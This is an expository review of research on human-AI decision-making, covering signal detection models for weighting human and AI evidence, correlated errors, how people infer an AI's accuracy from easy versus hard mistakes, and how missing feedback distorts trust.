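Choosing one source discards the other's information. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and machines decide from noisy evidence, describes how to use both. Suppose the two possible answers are "blue" and "orange", and each source gets a reading that tends to be higher when the answer is orange. A source's sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between its average readings in the two cases, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A source with a *d′* of 0 is guessing. A source that favours neither answer is right 84% of the time with a *d′* of 2 and 93% of the time with a *d′* of 3.

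The best way to combine independent readings is to add up how strongly each one favours orange over blue. If *x* is a source's reading, measured from the midpoint between its two averages, and the noise is normal with a variance of 1, the logarithm of the odds it gives for orange is

$$\ln\frac{e^{-(x - d'/2)^2/2}}{e^{-(x + d'/2)^2/2}} = d'x$$

So each reading counts in proportion to its source's *d′*. With these weights, the combined sensitivity is

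$$d'_{\text{team}} = \sqrt{d_H'^2 + d_A'^2}$$

where *H* is the human and *A* is the AI.

In the worked example, the AI's *d′* is 3.29 on easy questions and 0 on hard ones, while the person's is 1.68 and 0.51. The AI's evidence should therefore count about twice as much as the person's on easy questions and not at all on hard ones. Someone who weighs the evidence this way is right on 96.8% of easy questions, more than either source alone, and on 60% of hard ones. Their overall accuracy on the first mix is 89.4%, compared with 88% for someone who relies only on the better source at each difficulty level.

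A fixed weight will be wrong at most difficulties if the two sensitivities change at different rates. If the person keeps the two-to-one weighting on hard questions, the AI's noise masks some of what they know, and their accuracy falls from 60% to 54.6%. Overall, they would score 88.3% on the first mix and 67.3% on the second, where the correct weights would give 71.0%. Fixed weighting is still better than following the AI everywhere, because the person's own evidence still influences their answers.

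These figures assume that the AI shares the strength of its evidence. If it gives only an answer, the person can still adjust how much evidence they need before they overrule it. The calculation in *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of diagnostic aids, shows how far they should move their cutoff. When both answers are equally likely to begin with and the AI's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best shift, in standard deviations, is

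$$\frac{\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)}{d'_H}$$

For the person in the example, this comes to 1.75 on an easy question and 0 on a hard one. They should overrule the AI on easy questions only when their own evidence is very strong, and ignore the AI on hard ones. On easy questions, this raises accuracy only slightly, from the AI's 95% to about 95.5%.

People in experiments fall well short of these ideals. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange. Participants knew that their automated aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct. Across three experiments, the aid raised their accuracy from about 84% to about 90%. They would have reached 93% by copying it every time and about 96% by giving its judgments and their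 own the best weighting. They did no better when the aid reported the strength of its evidence than when it gave only a colour. Their overall performance was closest to what they would have achieved by deferring to the aid on a random 93% of trials, although their pattern of responses didn't fit that strategy well.

People also adjust too little to differences between aids. Bartlett and McCarley's later experiment, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, used aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People came close to the best possible performance with an aid that was little better than chance, but used highly reliable aids inefficiently. *Leaving money on the table*, with 127 participants, found the largest shortfalls when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Each participant worked at only one level of reliability and difficulty. Changing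 how much weight to give the aid from one question to the next, as the worked example requires, is presumably harder.

### When the person and the AI fail on the same questions

An AI that gets worse on hard questions is less of a problem if the person can take over on those questions, but the person may find them hard too. If the person in the worked example were right on only 45% of hard questions, the two accuracy curves would no longer cross. The best policy would then be to follow the AI on every question, and recognising hard questions would not help the person choose between the AI's answer and their own. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. It was right on 37.7% of them, while people working without help were right on only 28.4%.

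Even where the curves cross, shared errors reduce what a person could gain from better judgment about individual questions. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent at each level of difficulty, a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either source has it, would score 95.2% on the first mix. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, so that the other source failed whenever the better one did, the perfect chooser would score 88%. Someone who follows the AI only on easy questions gets the same score, so choosing between individual answers would add nothing once the person had taken difficulty into account.

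Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people and an AI model were right on different items. They used 3,957 items involving the oversight of AI systems, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and a Sonnet model from Anthropic was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only the model was right on 15.5%. Someone who always chose the right answer when either source gave it would therefore score 78.0%. That is 12.7 points better than the model alone, because the gain over the better source always equals the smaller of those two shares.

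If people and the model had been just as accurate but made independent errors, someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 87%. But people were right on about 76% of the items that the model got right and only 37% of those it got wrong. A second AI model would still have been less useful than a person, because the errors of the two models that Shi and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model.

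The practical gain was smaller than 12.7 points suggests. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. On average, their best rule for choosing between the person's answer and the model's did 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone. Seeing advice also seems to make people's errors more like the AI's. When people saw the model's three most likely answers, their accuracy on items it got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help, though this was not a controlled comparison.

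Shared errors also change how much weight each source should get. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and five neural networks identified objects in 4,800 distorted photographs. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model combined the judgments in pairs and estimated the correlation between the evidence behind them. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

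For two-option questions, if *ρ* is the correlation between the noise in the two sources' readings, the best combined sensitivity becomes

$$d'_{\text{team}} = \sqrt{\frac{d_H'^2 + d_A'^2 - 2\rho\, d_H' d_A'}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If two sources are each right 80% of the time, combining them gives 88.3% accuracy when their noise is independent, 84.3% when it has a correlation of 0.4, and 81.9% at 0.7. Adding an AI can therefore help a person more than adding a second, equally accurate person, because the AI's noise may be less correlated with the first person's.

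The loss is more serious when one source is much better than the other. On easy questions in the worked example, the combined accuracy falls from 96.8% with independent noise to 95.1% at a correlation of 0.4, barely above the AI's own 95%. The person's evidence adds nothing at all once the correlation reaches 0.51, the ratio of the smaller *d′* to the larger one. (A still higher correlation would help in theory, by letting the person subtract some of the shared noise, but only if they knew how large it was.)

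Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity differently, as a person and a network together beating both a pair of people and a pair of networks. They found this only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. In their theory, the two can differ more in accuracy when their judgments are less correlated, but the difference is still limited even at zero correlation. They call correlation the key limiting factor, and conclude that good advice should be accurate and as independent as possible of the person's own judgment.

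Errors that a person and an AI share do more harm when the person is unsure how accurate the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who wants a guarantee that using the AI will not make their predictions worse. If the forecaster knows exactly how good the AI is, almost any new information in its predictions is useful. If they know only a minimum for how closely its predictions track the truth, a positive correlation between its errors and their own shrinks the gain they can guarantee, sometimes to nothing. The forecaster can then use the AI safely only if it is good enough, and their own forecasts noisy enough, to make up for the correlated errors.

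Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and GPT models correlated at 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and at 0.22 on predictions of social science results. Their cautious way of combining the forecasts did not help on the first set and reduced the squared error by about 3% on the second. Telling the model to argue against the obvious view lowered both correlations but made only the second negative.

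People may also treat an AI's agreement as independent support when it is only weak confirmation, because the AI reached the same answer from the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mistake can make accurate advice harmful. Suppose a person averages ten equally noisy clues, and the AI averages four of the same ten. The AI adds no information, but if the person combines the two estimates as though they were independent, those four clues count double and the expected squared error rises by about 12%. In the paper's model, people who make this mistake still benefit from advice when the AI's evidence overlaps only a little with their own. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. With large overlap, either the person or the AI should decide alone.

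Radiologists seem to make this mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, which found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and did not account for the overlap between the two. Unless those errors could be corrected, it was best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

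## What people conclude from an easy error or a hard one

People often judge how accurate an adviser is by watching it succeed and fail. Errors on easy questions tend to lower their trust more than errors on hard ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) showed this in two experiments in which people searched for targets with help from an automated aid.

In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made errors either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and the errors were either misses or false alarms. In both experiments, people whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less than people whose aid made errors only on difficult trials. They also disagreed with it more often on difficult trials, needed less evidence before reporting a target, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar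 effects.

The first experiment is more informative. An aid that misses targets only on easy trials is a good guide on difficult ones, where people most need help, yet participants with such an aid rejected its advice on the difficult trials. In the second experiment, both aids made errors on difficult trials, so people had some reason to doubt either one there.

### Why a hard question excuses a failure

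The psychologist Bernard Weiner's 1985 attribution theory describes how people explain successes and failures. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) applies it to automated systems. When a system fails, people consider how much control it had over the cause and how likely that cause is to recur. If they can blame a hard task, which is a cause outside the system, they blame the system less and think another failure less likely, so they lose less trust.

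In a study by Candrian and Scherer, 286 people predicted students' first-year grades over 12 rounds with forecasts from a computer system. The forecasts were almost perfect except in round six, when the system was off by more than 20%. People who found the task harder thought the system had less control over the cause of the error. Those who thought it had less control expected fewer repeats, and those who expected fewer repeats were more satisfied with the system. But the links were weak. Multiplying the three coefficients (−0.233, 0.122 and −0.109) gives an effect on satisfaction of only about 0.003 for each point of perceived difficulty, on scales from 1 to 7.

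Candrian and Scherer then varied the difficulty themselves. They told 657 people that cryptocurrency prices are much less stable than stock prices, then had each person forecast one or the other. Again the system made one large error. Afterwards, trust averaged 66.6 out of 100 in the cryptocurrency group and 63.2 in the stock group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained after adjusting for trust just before the error. This fits the attribution account, though the effect is small and the two markets differ in more than difficulty.

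Another explanation is that people notice easy errors more. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* gives this as the reason failures on easy tasks damage trust more. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, which examines how the brain responds to an automated agent's errors, likewise suggests that an easy task makes an error stand out. Someone who can plainly see a target knows at once that the aid has missed it. On a hard question, a wrong answer can look right, and Zhou and colleagues' participants often accepted wrong answers to questions they knew were hard.

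Both explanations could be true. An experiment could separate them by telling people whether each answer was right, so that hard errors are as visible as easy ones. If easy errors do more damage only because people notice them more, they should then do no more damage than hard ones.

### Human projection

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) offer a more exact account, which they call human projection. They suppose that people judge an AI much as they would judge a student taking an exam.

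The model assumes people believe that whoever or whatever is doing the tasks (the "agent") has a single level of ability, *θ*, in a subject such as mathematics, and that each task has a difficulty, *δ*. The agent's chance of success, *p(θ, δ)*, rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The Rasch model, which Li and colleagues used to compare exam questions, is one example.

The next assumption is about which results reveal most. Take a strong agent with ability *θ′* and a weak one with ability *θ*, and a hard task with difficulty *δ′* and an easy one with difficulty *δ*. Then

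$$\frac{p(\theta',\delta')}{p(\theta,\delta')} \;\ge\; \frac{p(\theta',\delta)}{p(\theta,\delta)}$$

The strong agent is ahead on both tasks, but by a larger ratio on the hard one, so success there is better evidence of strength. With failures, the ratio between the two agents is most lopsided on easy tasks, because strong agents almost never fail them. (The February 2025 version of the paper prints the inequality for failures the other way round, which looks like a slip, since its predictions need this direction.)

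Suppose a strong agent solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent solves 80% and 20%. An observer who thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak expects it to solve 40% of hard problems. The table shows what the observer should think after seeing one result.

| Result | Chance that the agent is strong | Expected accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard problem | 75% | 50% |
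| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 42% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 24% |

An easy success changes little, because almost any agent would manage it. An easy failure nearly settles the matter.

So far the reasoning is sound, as long as the observer knows which problems are hard for the agent. Projection comes in when the agent is an AI and the observer judges difficulty partly by what people find hard:

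$$\tilde{\delta}_A = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

Here *δ_H* is human difficulty, *δ_A* is AI difficulty, and *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by supposing that the observer starts by assuming that the same things are hard for the AI as for people, and combines this assumption with a vague impression of what is actually hard for the AI. The vaguer the impression, the larger *λ* should be. They therefore don't insist on calling projection a bias, because a user who knows almost nothing about an AI needs some starting assumption.

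### Tests with school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model on 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. To measure how hard people found each problem, they collected an average of about 41 answers per problem from adults recruited online. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed on roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

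They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and another 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's, with rewards for accuracy. Each participant attempted ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. Expected accuracy for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. People therefore overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Expected accuracy for a randomly chosen person fell about twice as steeply, from about 85% to 30%.

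The gentler slope may arise because people think computers are good at mathematics, rather than because they project only part of human difficulty onto AI. A strong student's accuracy also falls less as the problems get harder. Dreyfuss and Raux checked this by looking at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Their expectations of others fell by 0.35 percentage points for each point of difficulty, close to the 0.32 for ChatGPT.

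In another part of the experiment, about 800 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. The different problem was one of either the easiest or the hardest in the set. As the model predicts, estimates rose more when ChatGPT had solved a hard problem than when it had solved an easy one, and fell more when it had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one. The fitted slopes imply that the difference between easy and hard problems was about 13 percentage points for successes and about five for failures.

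Participants saw whether ChatGPT's answer was right, so a difference in how easily they noticed errors can't explain these results. But similarity between problems might explain some of the effect, as Dreyfuss and Raux point out. Participants always made predictions about a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem may have counted for more because the two were alike. With failures, similarity would work against the predicted effect by making a failure on a hard problem more worrying, which may be why the difference was smaller.

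### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

Suppose a manager has to assign easy and hard tasks to either people or an AI. The manager knows how good people are at both, but learns about the AI only by giving it tasks. With complete projection, the manager assumes the AI has a single level of ability on the same scale as people's, and so is either better than people at both kinds of task or worse at both. The manager therefore ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing, even when it would be best to use it for only one kind of task.

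Dreyfuss and Raux prove this using a game theory concept called Berk–Nash equilibrium. In their setting, the manager makes the best decision given the manager's beliefs, and those beliefs fit the results of that decision as well as the manager's mistaken model allows. Using the AI for only one kind of task is never an equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium not to use the AI at all, because a manager who never tries it sees no results that could correct a low opinion of it.

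The accuracies from their next experiment show how this can happen. People solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of both. The estimates below come from fitting the Rasch model to those accuracies. A manager who tries the AI only on hard problems sees it far outperform people, concludes that it would solve about 96% of the easy ones, and hands those over too. The AI then solves only 66% of them, but the single level of ability that best fits both results implies about 90% on easy problems and 42% on hard ones, which is still better than people on both. More data will not correct this, because no single level of ability fits equal accuracy on problems of such different difficulty. A manager who begins with easy problems sees the AI do worse than people, expects it to solve only 14% of the hard ones, and stops using it.

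In the experiment, participants made 60 choices between a random person and the AI. A coloured border showed whether each problem came from the easy or the hard set, and participants learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. They then decided whether to use a person or the AI for ten more problems of each kind. Some participants had an AI called Morgan, with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others had the same AI, called "black box", with no human features. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the human-like version to encourage projection.

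At the end, 34% of the people with the human-like AI chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the human-like AI group and 73% of the black box group did. More than half of each group therefore made a choice that, under the model, nobody with complete projection would keep making. Projection seems to be a tendency that is stronger in some people than in others.

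The groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier sample of 309, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which set was harder for humans, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the later one. The black-box description also made people expect less of the AI in general, but the difference in full adoption remained after adjusting for this.

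### Mistakes that no person would make

People can project more than difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to answers that the site's staff have checked, so its usual mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. Some of these mistakes look more human than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but a person might have misheard the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food is equally unhelpful, and it would be a much stranger mistake for a person to make.

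Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real exchanges like these, in which parents had rated both answers as equally useless but one as a more reasonable misunderstanding. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings for half the participants and strange ones for the other half. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after strange mistakes than after reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. When participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% chose the chatbot after strange mistakes and 49% after reasonable ones.

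All the answers came from the same chatbot, Dewey, so its accuracy was the same for both groups. Dreyfuss and Raux also tracked who used it within the next three weeks. In one group 1.3% did, and in the other 3.3%. That is about 6 people and 15 people, too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found something similar with preferences. Participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

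### From one answer to another question

People often see no connection between a language model's answer to one question and how well it will answer another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates. They collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task, favouring such pairs.

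People were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than a right one. For randomly chosen pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. One example fits Dreyfuss and Raux's account well. Seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour had little effect on whether people would expect it to answer a complex chemistry question, but seeing it get the colour question wrong was more likely to change their expectations. Vafa and colleagues caution that their examples do not hold universally.

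They also show how people's generalisations can make a better model less useful. Imagine a model that can answer only arithmetic questions, and another that can also answer multivariable calculus questions but fails on simpler single-variable ones. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second is good at all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model is right every time the user relies on it, and the second only two times in three.

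Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by using BERT's predictions of people's beliefs to score eight models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. A model scored well if people would expect it to succeed where it did and fail where it failed. GPT-4 had the best score when successes and failures counted equally, but the worst when failures counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99% sure of an answer before relying on it. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

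The gap was small, however, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the best model 0.392. At that setting, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. People would therefore give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it failed, and the best-scoring model about 61%. With 500 sampled pairs of questions, a one-point difference could easily be chance. The scores are better evidence that people's doubts were a poor guide to the errors of all eight models than that the models differed. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and people have had much more practice with language models since then.

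### When the difficulty of the errors made no clear difference

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected errors on easy tasks to make people less willing to use an AI tool. Dreyfuss and Raux's results supported this expectation, as did an earlier study by Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), which found that people thought a model less accurate when it failed on tasks labelled "easy" than when it failed on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible".

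In the experiment, 577 American adults watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams, which ranged from a simple chain of three boxes to a branching arrangement of seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

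People bid less after more errors, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made no significant difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap of about one cent before rounding (p = 0.16).

Difficulty may still have an effect. The standard error of the difference was about one cent, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from one cent in the opposite direction to three cents in the expected direction. Two extra errors lowered bids by two or three cents, so the experiment could not rule out that making errors easy instead of hard lowers bids as much as adding two errors does.

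Some other measures did show an effect. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the tasks, and their ratings changed less favorably after easy errors than after hard ones. The evidence for this is thin (p = 0.036 on a one-sided test, or about 0.07 on a two-sided one). People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid clearly less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this difference in bids in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a fresh test.

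The paper explains its main result by distinguishing two features of an AI's pattern of errors, alignment and clarity. Alignment is how well the pattern fits what people expected, and clarity is how sure people are of where the AI succeeds and fails. A pattern that fits expectations becomes clear quickly, because people need only a few examples to confirm it. But an unexpected pattern can also be clear, if it is easy to see or people have had enough experience with it. For example, calculators are far better than humans at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, and people use them without hesitation.

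In the diagram experiment, errors on simple diagrams were unexpected but probably as easy to see as errors on complex ones, because the ten diagrams came in order of difficulty and all the errors fell close together at one end. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one answer before they revised their estimate, so they had to assume something about how accuracy varies, and human difficulty was the obvious choice. Anthis and colleagues expect that errors with no visible pattern would reduce reliance more than errors with a clear but unexpected one, and they propose an experiment to test this.

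The average bid may also hide some of what people learned. The new diagrams included two easy, two hard and four in between. Someone who had noticed that the tool failed on easy diagrams should bid little on those and more on hard ones, and someone who had noticed that it failed on hard diagrams should do the reverse. The two could have the same average bid even though each had learned where the tool fails.

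### An adviser that fails only on hard questions

In most of these experiments, when an adviser errs only on hard questions, people find its errors understandable and don't conclude that it is incompetent in general. Projection also helps them judge such an adviser, since the questions they find hard are hard for it too. Suppose people expected the adviser from the opening example to get 90% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones right, as they expected of ChatGPT. Its true accuracy is 95% and 50%, so they would underestimate it by 5 points on easy questions and overestimate it by 15 on hard ones. If they instead expected its average accuracy of 72.5% on both, they would be off by 22.5 points each time.

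Excusing an adviser's error because the question was hard can still mislead people. According to the attribution account, blaming the task makes people think another failure is less likely. That is reasonable if the next question will probably be easier. But an adviser that failed because the question was hard will tend to fail again on equally hard questions, so someone who works on such questions every day should expect repeated errors.

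Projection can mislead people about whether an adviser is better than they are, even when they are right about which questions it is more likely to get wrong. In the earlier worked example, the person is right on 80% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and the AI is right on 95% and 50%. If this person projects completely and has seen the AI answer only easy questions, then under the Rasch model they would expect it to be right on about 88% of hard ones. After seeing equal numbers of both, they would come to expect 82% on easy questions and 63% on hard ones. In either case they would think the AI better than themselves on both kinds of question, so they would follow it on hard ones, where they would do better alone. Most participants in the delegation experiment avoided this kind of mistake, but a coloured border marked the hard problems for them.

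## How much experience it takes to learn where an adviser fails

People who start with the wrong idea of an adviser can correct it by keeping count of when the adviser is right. How long this takes depends on how far the adviser's accuracy is from their own. If the adviser is right with probability *p* on some kind of question, the share it gets right in a sample of *n* such questions has a standard error of

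$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is roughly how far that share tends to stray from *p* by chance. A common rule of thumb is to trust a gap only if it is at least two standard errors wide. To establish a gap of size *g*, a person therefore needs about

$$n = \frac{4p(1-p)}{g^2}$$

questions. In the worked example, the AI is right on 95% of easy questions and the person on 80%. The formula gives 8.4, so nine easy questions are enough to show that the AI is better. On hard questions the AI is right 50% of the time and the person 60%, and the formula gives 100. If a fifth of all questions are hard, the person has to work through 500 questions to meet 100 hard ones. The hard questions take longer partly because the gap is smaller, but mostly because the results of an adviser that is right half the time vary much more by chance.

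The calculation assumes that the person knows their own accuracy, can tell easy questions from hard ones, learns the right answer every time and remembers the count. It also assumes that the AI scores exactly its true average in the sample. In practice the AI would beat that average about half the time, and the gap would then look too small to trust. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the person needs about 200 hard questions, or 1,000 in all. If they have to estimate their own accuracy from the same questions, and their errors are independent of the AI's, the original figures of nine and 100 rise to 37 and 196. Nine is also optimistic because the formula is rough for small samples. An adviser no better than the person would get nine easy questions in a row right 13% of the time.

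It is much quicker to learn that the AI does worse on hard questions than on easy ones. That gap is 45 points, and about six questions of each kind would show it, which means about 30 questions in all. So a user may soon know that an adviser is weaker on hard questions, but need hundreds more to find out whether it is weaker than they are. (Even if participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's 60-choice delegation experiment had known how accurate people were, they would have needed about 62 easy problems to establish the AI's 12-point disadvantage on those.)

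### Late, missing and selective feedback

Few users find out the right answer every time. People mostly ask an AI about things they don't already know, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, so they will struggle to notice its errors. The outcome of financial or career advice may take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides bad advice, and some historical or political questions never get a settled answer.

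Feedback of this kind is probably scarcest on hard questions. Anyone can check a proposed anagram at once, but checking a difficult diagnosis may take months. Suppose the person in the example checks every easy answer but only one hard answer in ten. They would need 5,000 questions to check 100 hard answers. They would also overestimate the AI's accuracy. Of every 100 questions, they would check 80 easy answers and two hard ones, and the AI would be right on about 94% of those, compared with 86% of all questions.

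People's own decisions can also hide the outcome. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, observe that a college never finds out how an applicant it rejected would have done. Similarly, a lender who refuses every loan the AI advises against will see which of the loans the AI approved go bad, but not which of the rejected borrowers would have repaid. If the lender refuses a loan that the AI recommended, the lender never learns whether that advice was right.

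People also don't learn the outcome when they stop consulting an adviser. This leads to what psychologists call the hot stove effect. People avoid what has disappointed them, so they collect little evidence that could correct a bad impression, while a good impression leads to more use, which corrects it if it is wrong. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the effect occurs even when people only use the adviser less after a bad start, rather than avoiding it completely, and average their experience correctly.

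For example, two people might use an adviser that is right 70% of the time. In the first ten questions, one sees nine right answers and the other five, so their first estimates average 70%. The first person then asks 90 more questions and the second only ten more. If the adviser is right on 70% of these, the first person ends with an estimate of 72% and the second with 60%. Their estimates now average 66%, because the second person asked too few further questions to correct a low first estimate. Most of the research on this effect concerns risky choices and trust in other people, but the same logic applies to an AI that a user can decide not to ask.

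### What people learn without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested how much feedback matters. Students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five questions from this set with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

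In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of them adopted the answer of an assistant that had always been right, and 61% adopted the answer of one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, where students got no feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. This time, the assistant argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which the student had answered correctly and with confidence. With feedback, 67% of students gave in to a previously reliable assistant and 21% to a previously unreliable one. Without feedback, 38% gave in to the reliable assistant and 48% to the unreliable one, a difference that could be due to chance. Feedback made students much better at telling the assistants apart, but it also made them more likely to drop a correct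 answer when a previously reliable assistant was wrong.

People's own knowledge can sometimes take the place of feedback. The first conversation in each of the first two experiments was about a question the student felt sure of. In that conversation, assistants that disagreed with the student persuaded them 84% of the time when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for a falsehood. On the final questions, which students felt least sure of, assistants arguing for the truth were no more persuasive than those arguing for a falsehood. An adviser that fails mainly on questions its users find hard would therefore make most of its errors where users are least able to notice them. However, these assistants were trying to persuade, and an ordinary adviser's mistakes may be easier to spot.

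Other experiments also suggest that people learn little without good feedback. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received AI recommendations without feedback and, as a group, showed no learning over time. *Mechanisms of mistrust* found that people were better at learning how far to trust different sources of information with full feedback than with noisy feedback.

### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

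When people can't see whether an adviser is right, they may judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones people usually feel sure about. Each person worked with one of three models, all 70% accurate on these cases. One model agreed with the majority's prediction on 40% of the cases, another on 70% and the third on 100%. Nobody received feedback.

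Lu and Yin then measured reliance on ten cases that people usually feel unsure about, where all three models gave identical predictions. People who had seen more agreement on the first 20 cases switched to the model's answer more often on these ten, whether it was right or wrong. They were relying on a judgment of the model that they had formed on questions that felt easy.

Agreement does carry some information. If an AI is right with probability *a*, a person is right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, they agree on two-option questions with probability

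$$ah + (1-a)(1-h) = (1-h) + (2h-1)a$$

The factor 2*h* − 1 is the rate at which agreement rises with the AI's accuracy. In the worked example it is 0.6 on easy questions, so agreement rises by six points when the AI's accuracy rises by ten. On hard questions it is 0.2. A person who relied on agreement alone would need about 88 easy questions, instead of nine, to learn that the AI is better than they are on those. To learn that it is worse on hard questions, they would need 2,500 hard ones, or 12,500 questions in all. If the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, agreement also makes the AI look better than it is.

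Agreement seems to affect people's stated trust in an adviser more than their choice of adviser. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) varied agreement and accuracy separately and found that, without feedback, stated trust followed agreement and not accuracy. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants chose between an accurate adviser and one that agreed with them more. Without feedback, they had no overall preference; some always chose the accurate adviser, some always chose the agreeing one, and the rest chose each some of the time. With feedback, they chose the accurate adviser about 83% of the time.

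In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told them after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. People then relied more on the more accurate model, and agreement no longer had a clear effect. But an overall accuracy figure doesn't help people distinguish easy questions from hard ones. It may not even hold for their own work, because a model's accuracy on one set of data can be an unreliable guide to its accuracy on different data, as He, Bharos and Gadiraju note in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*.

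### Simple and consistent patterns of failure

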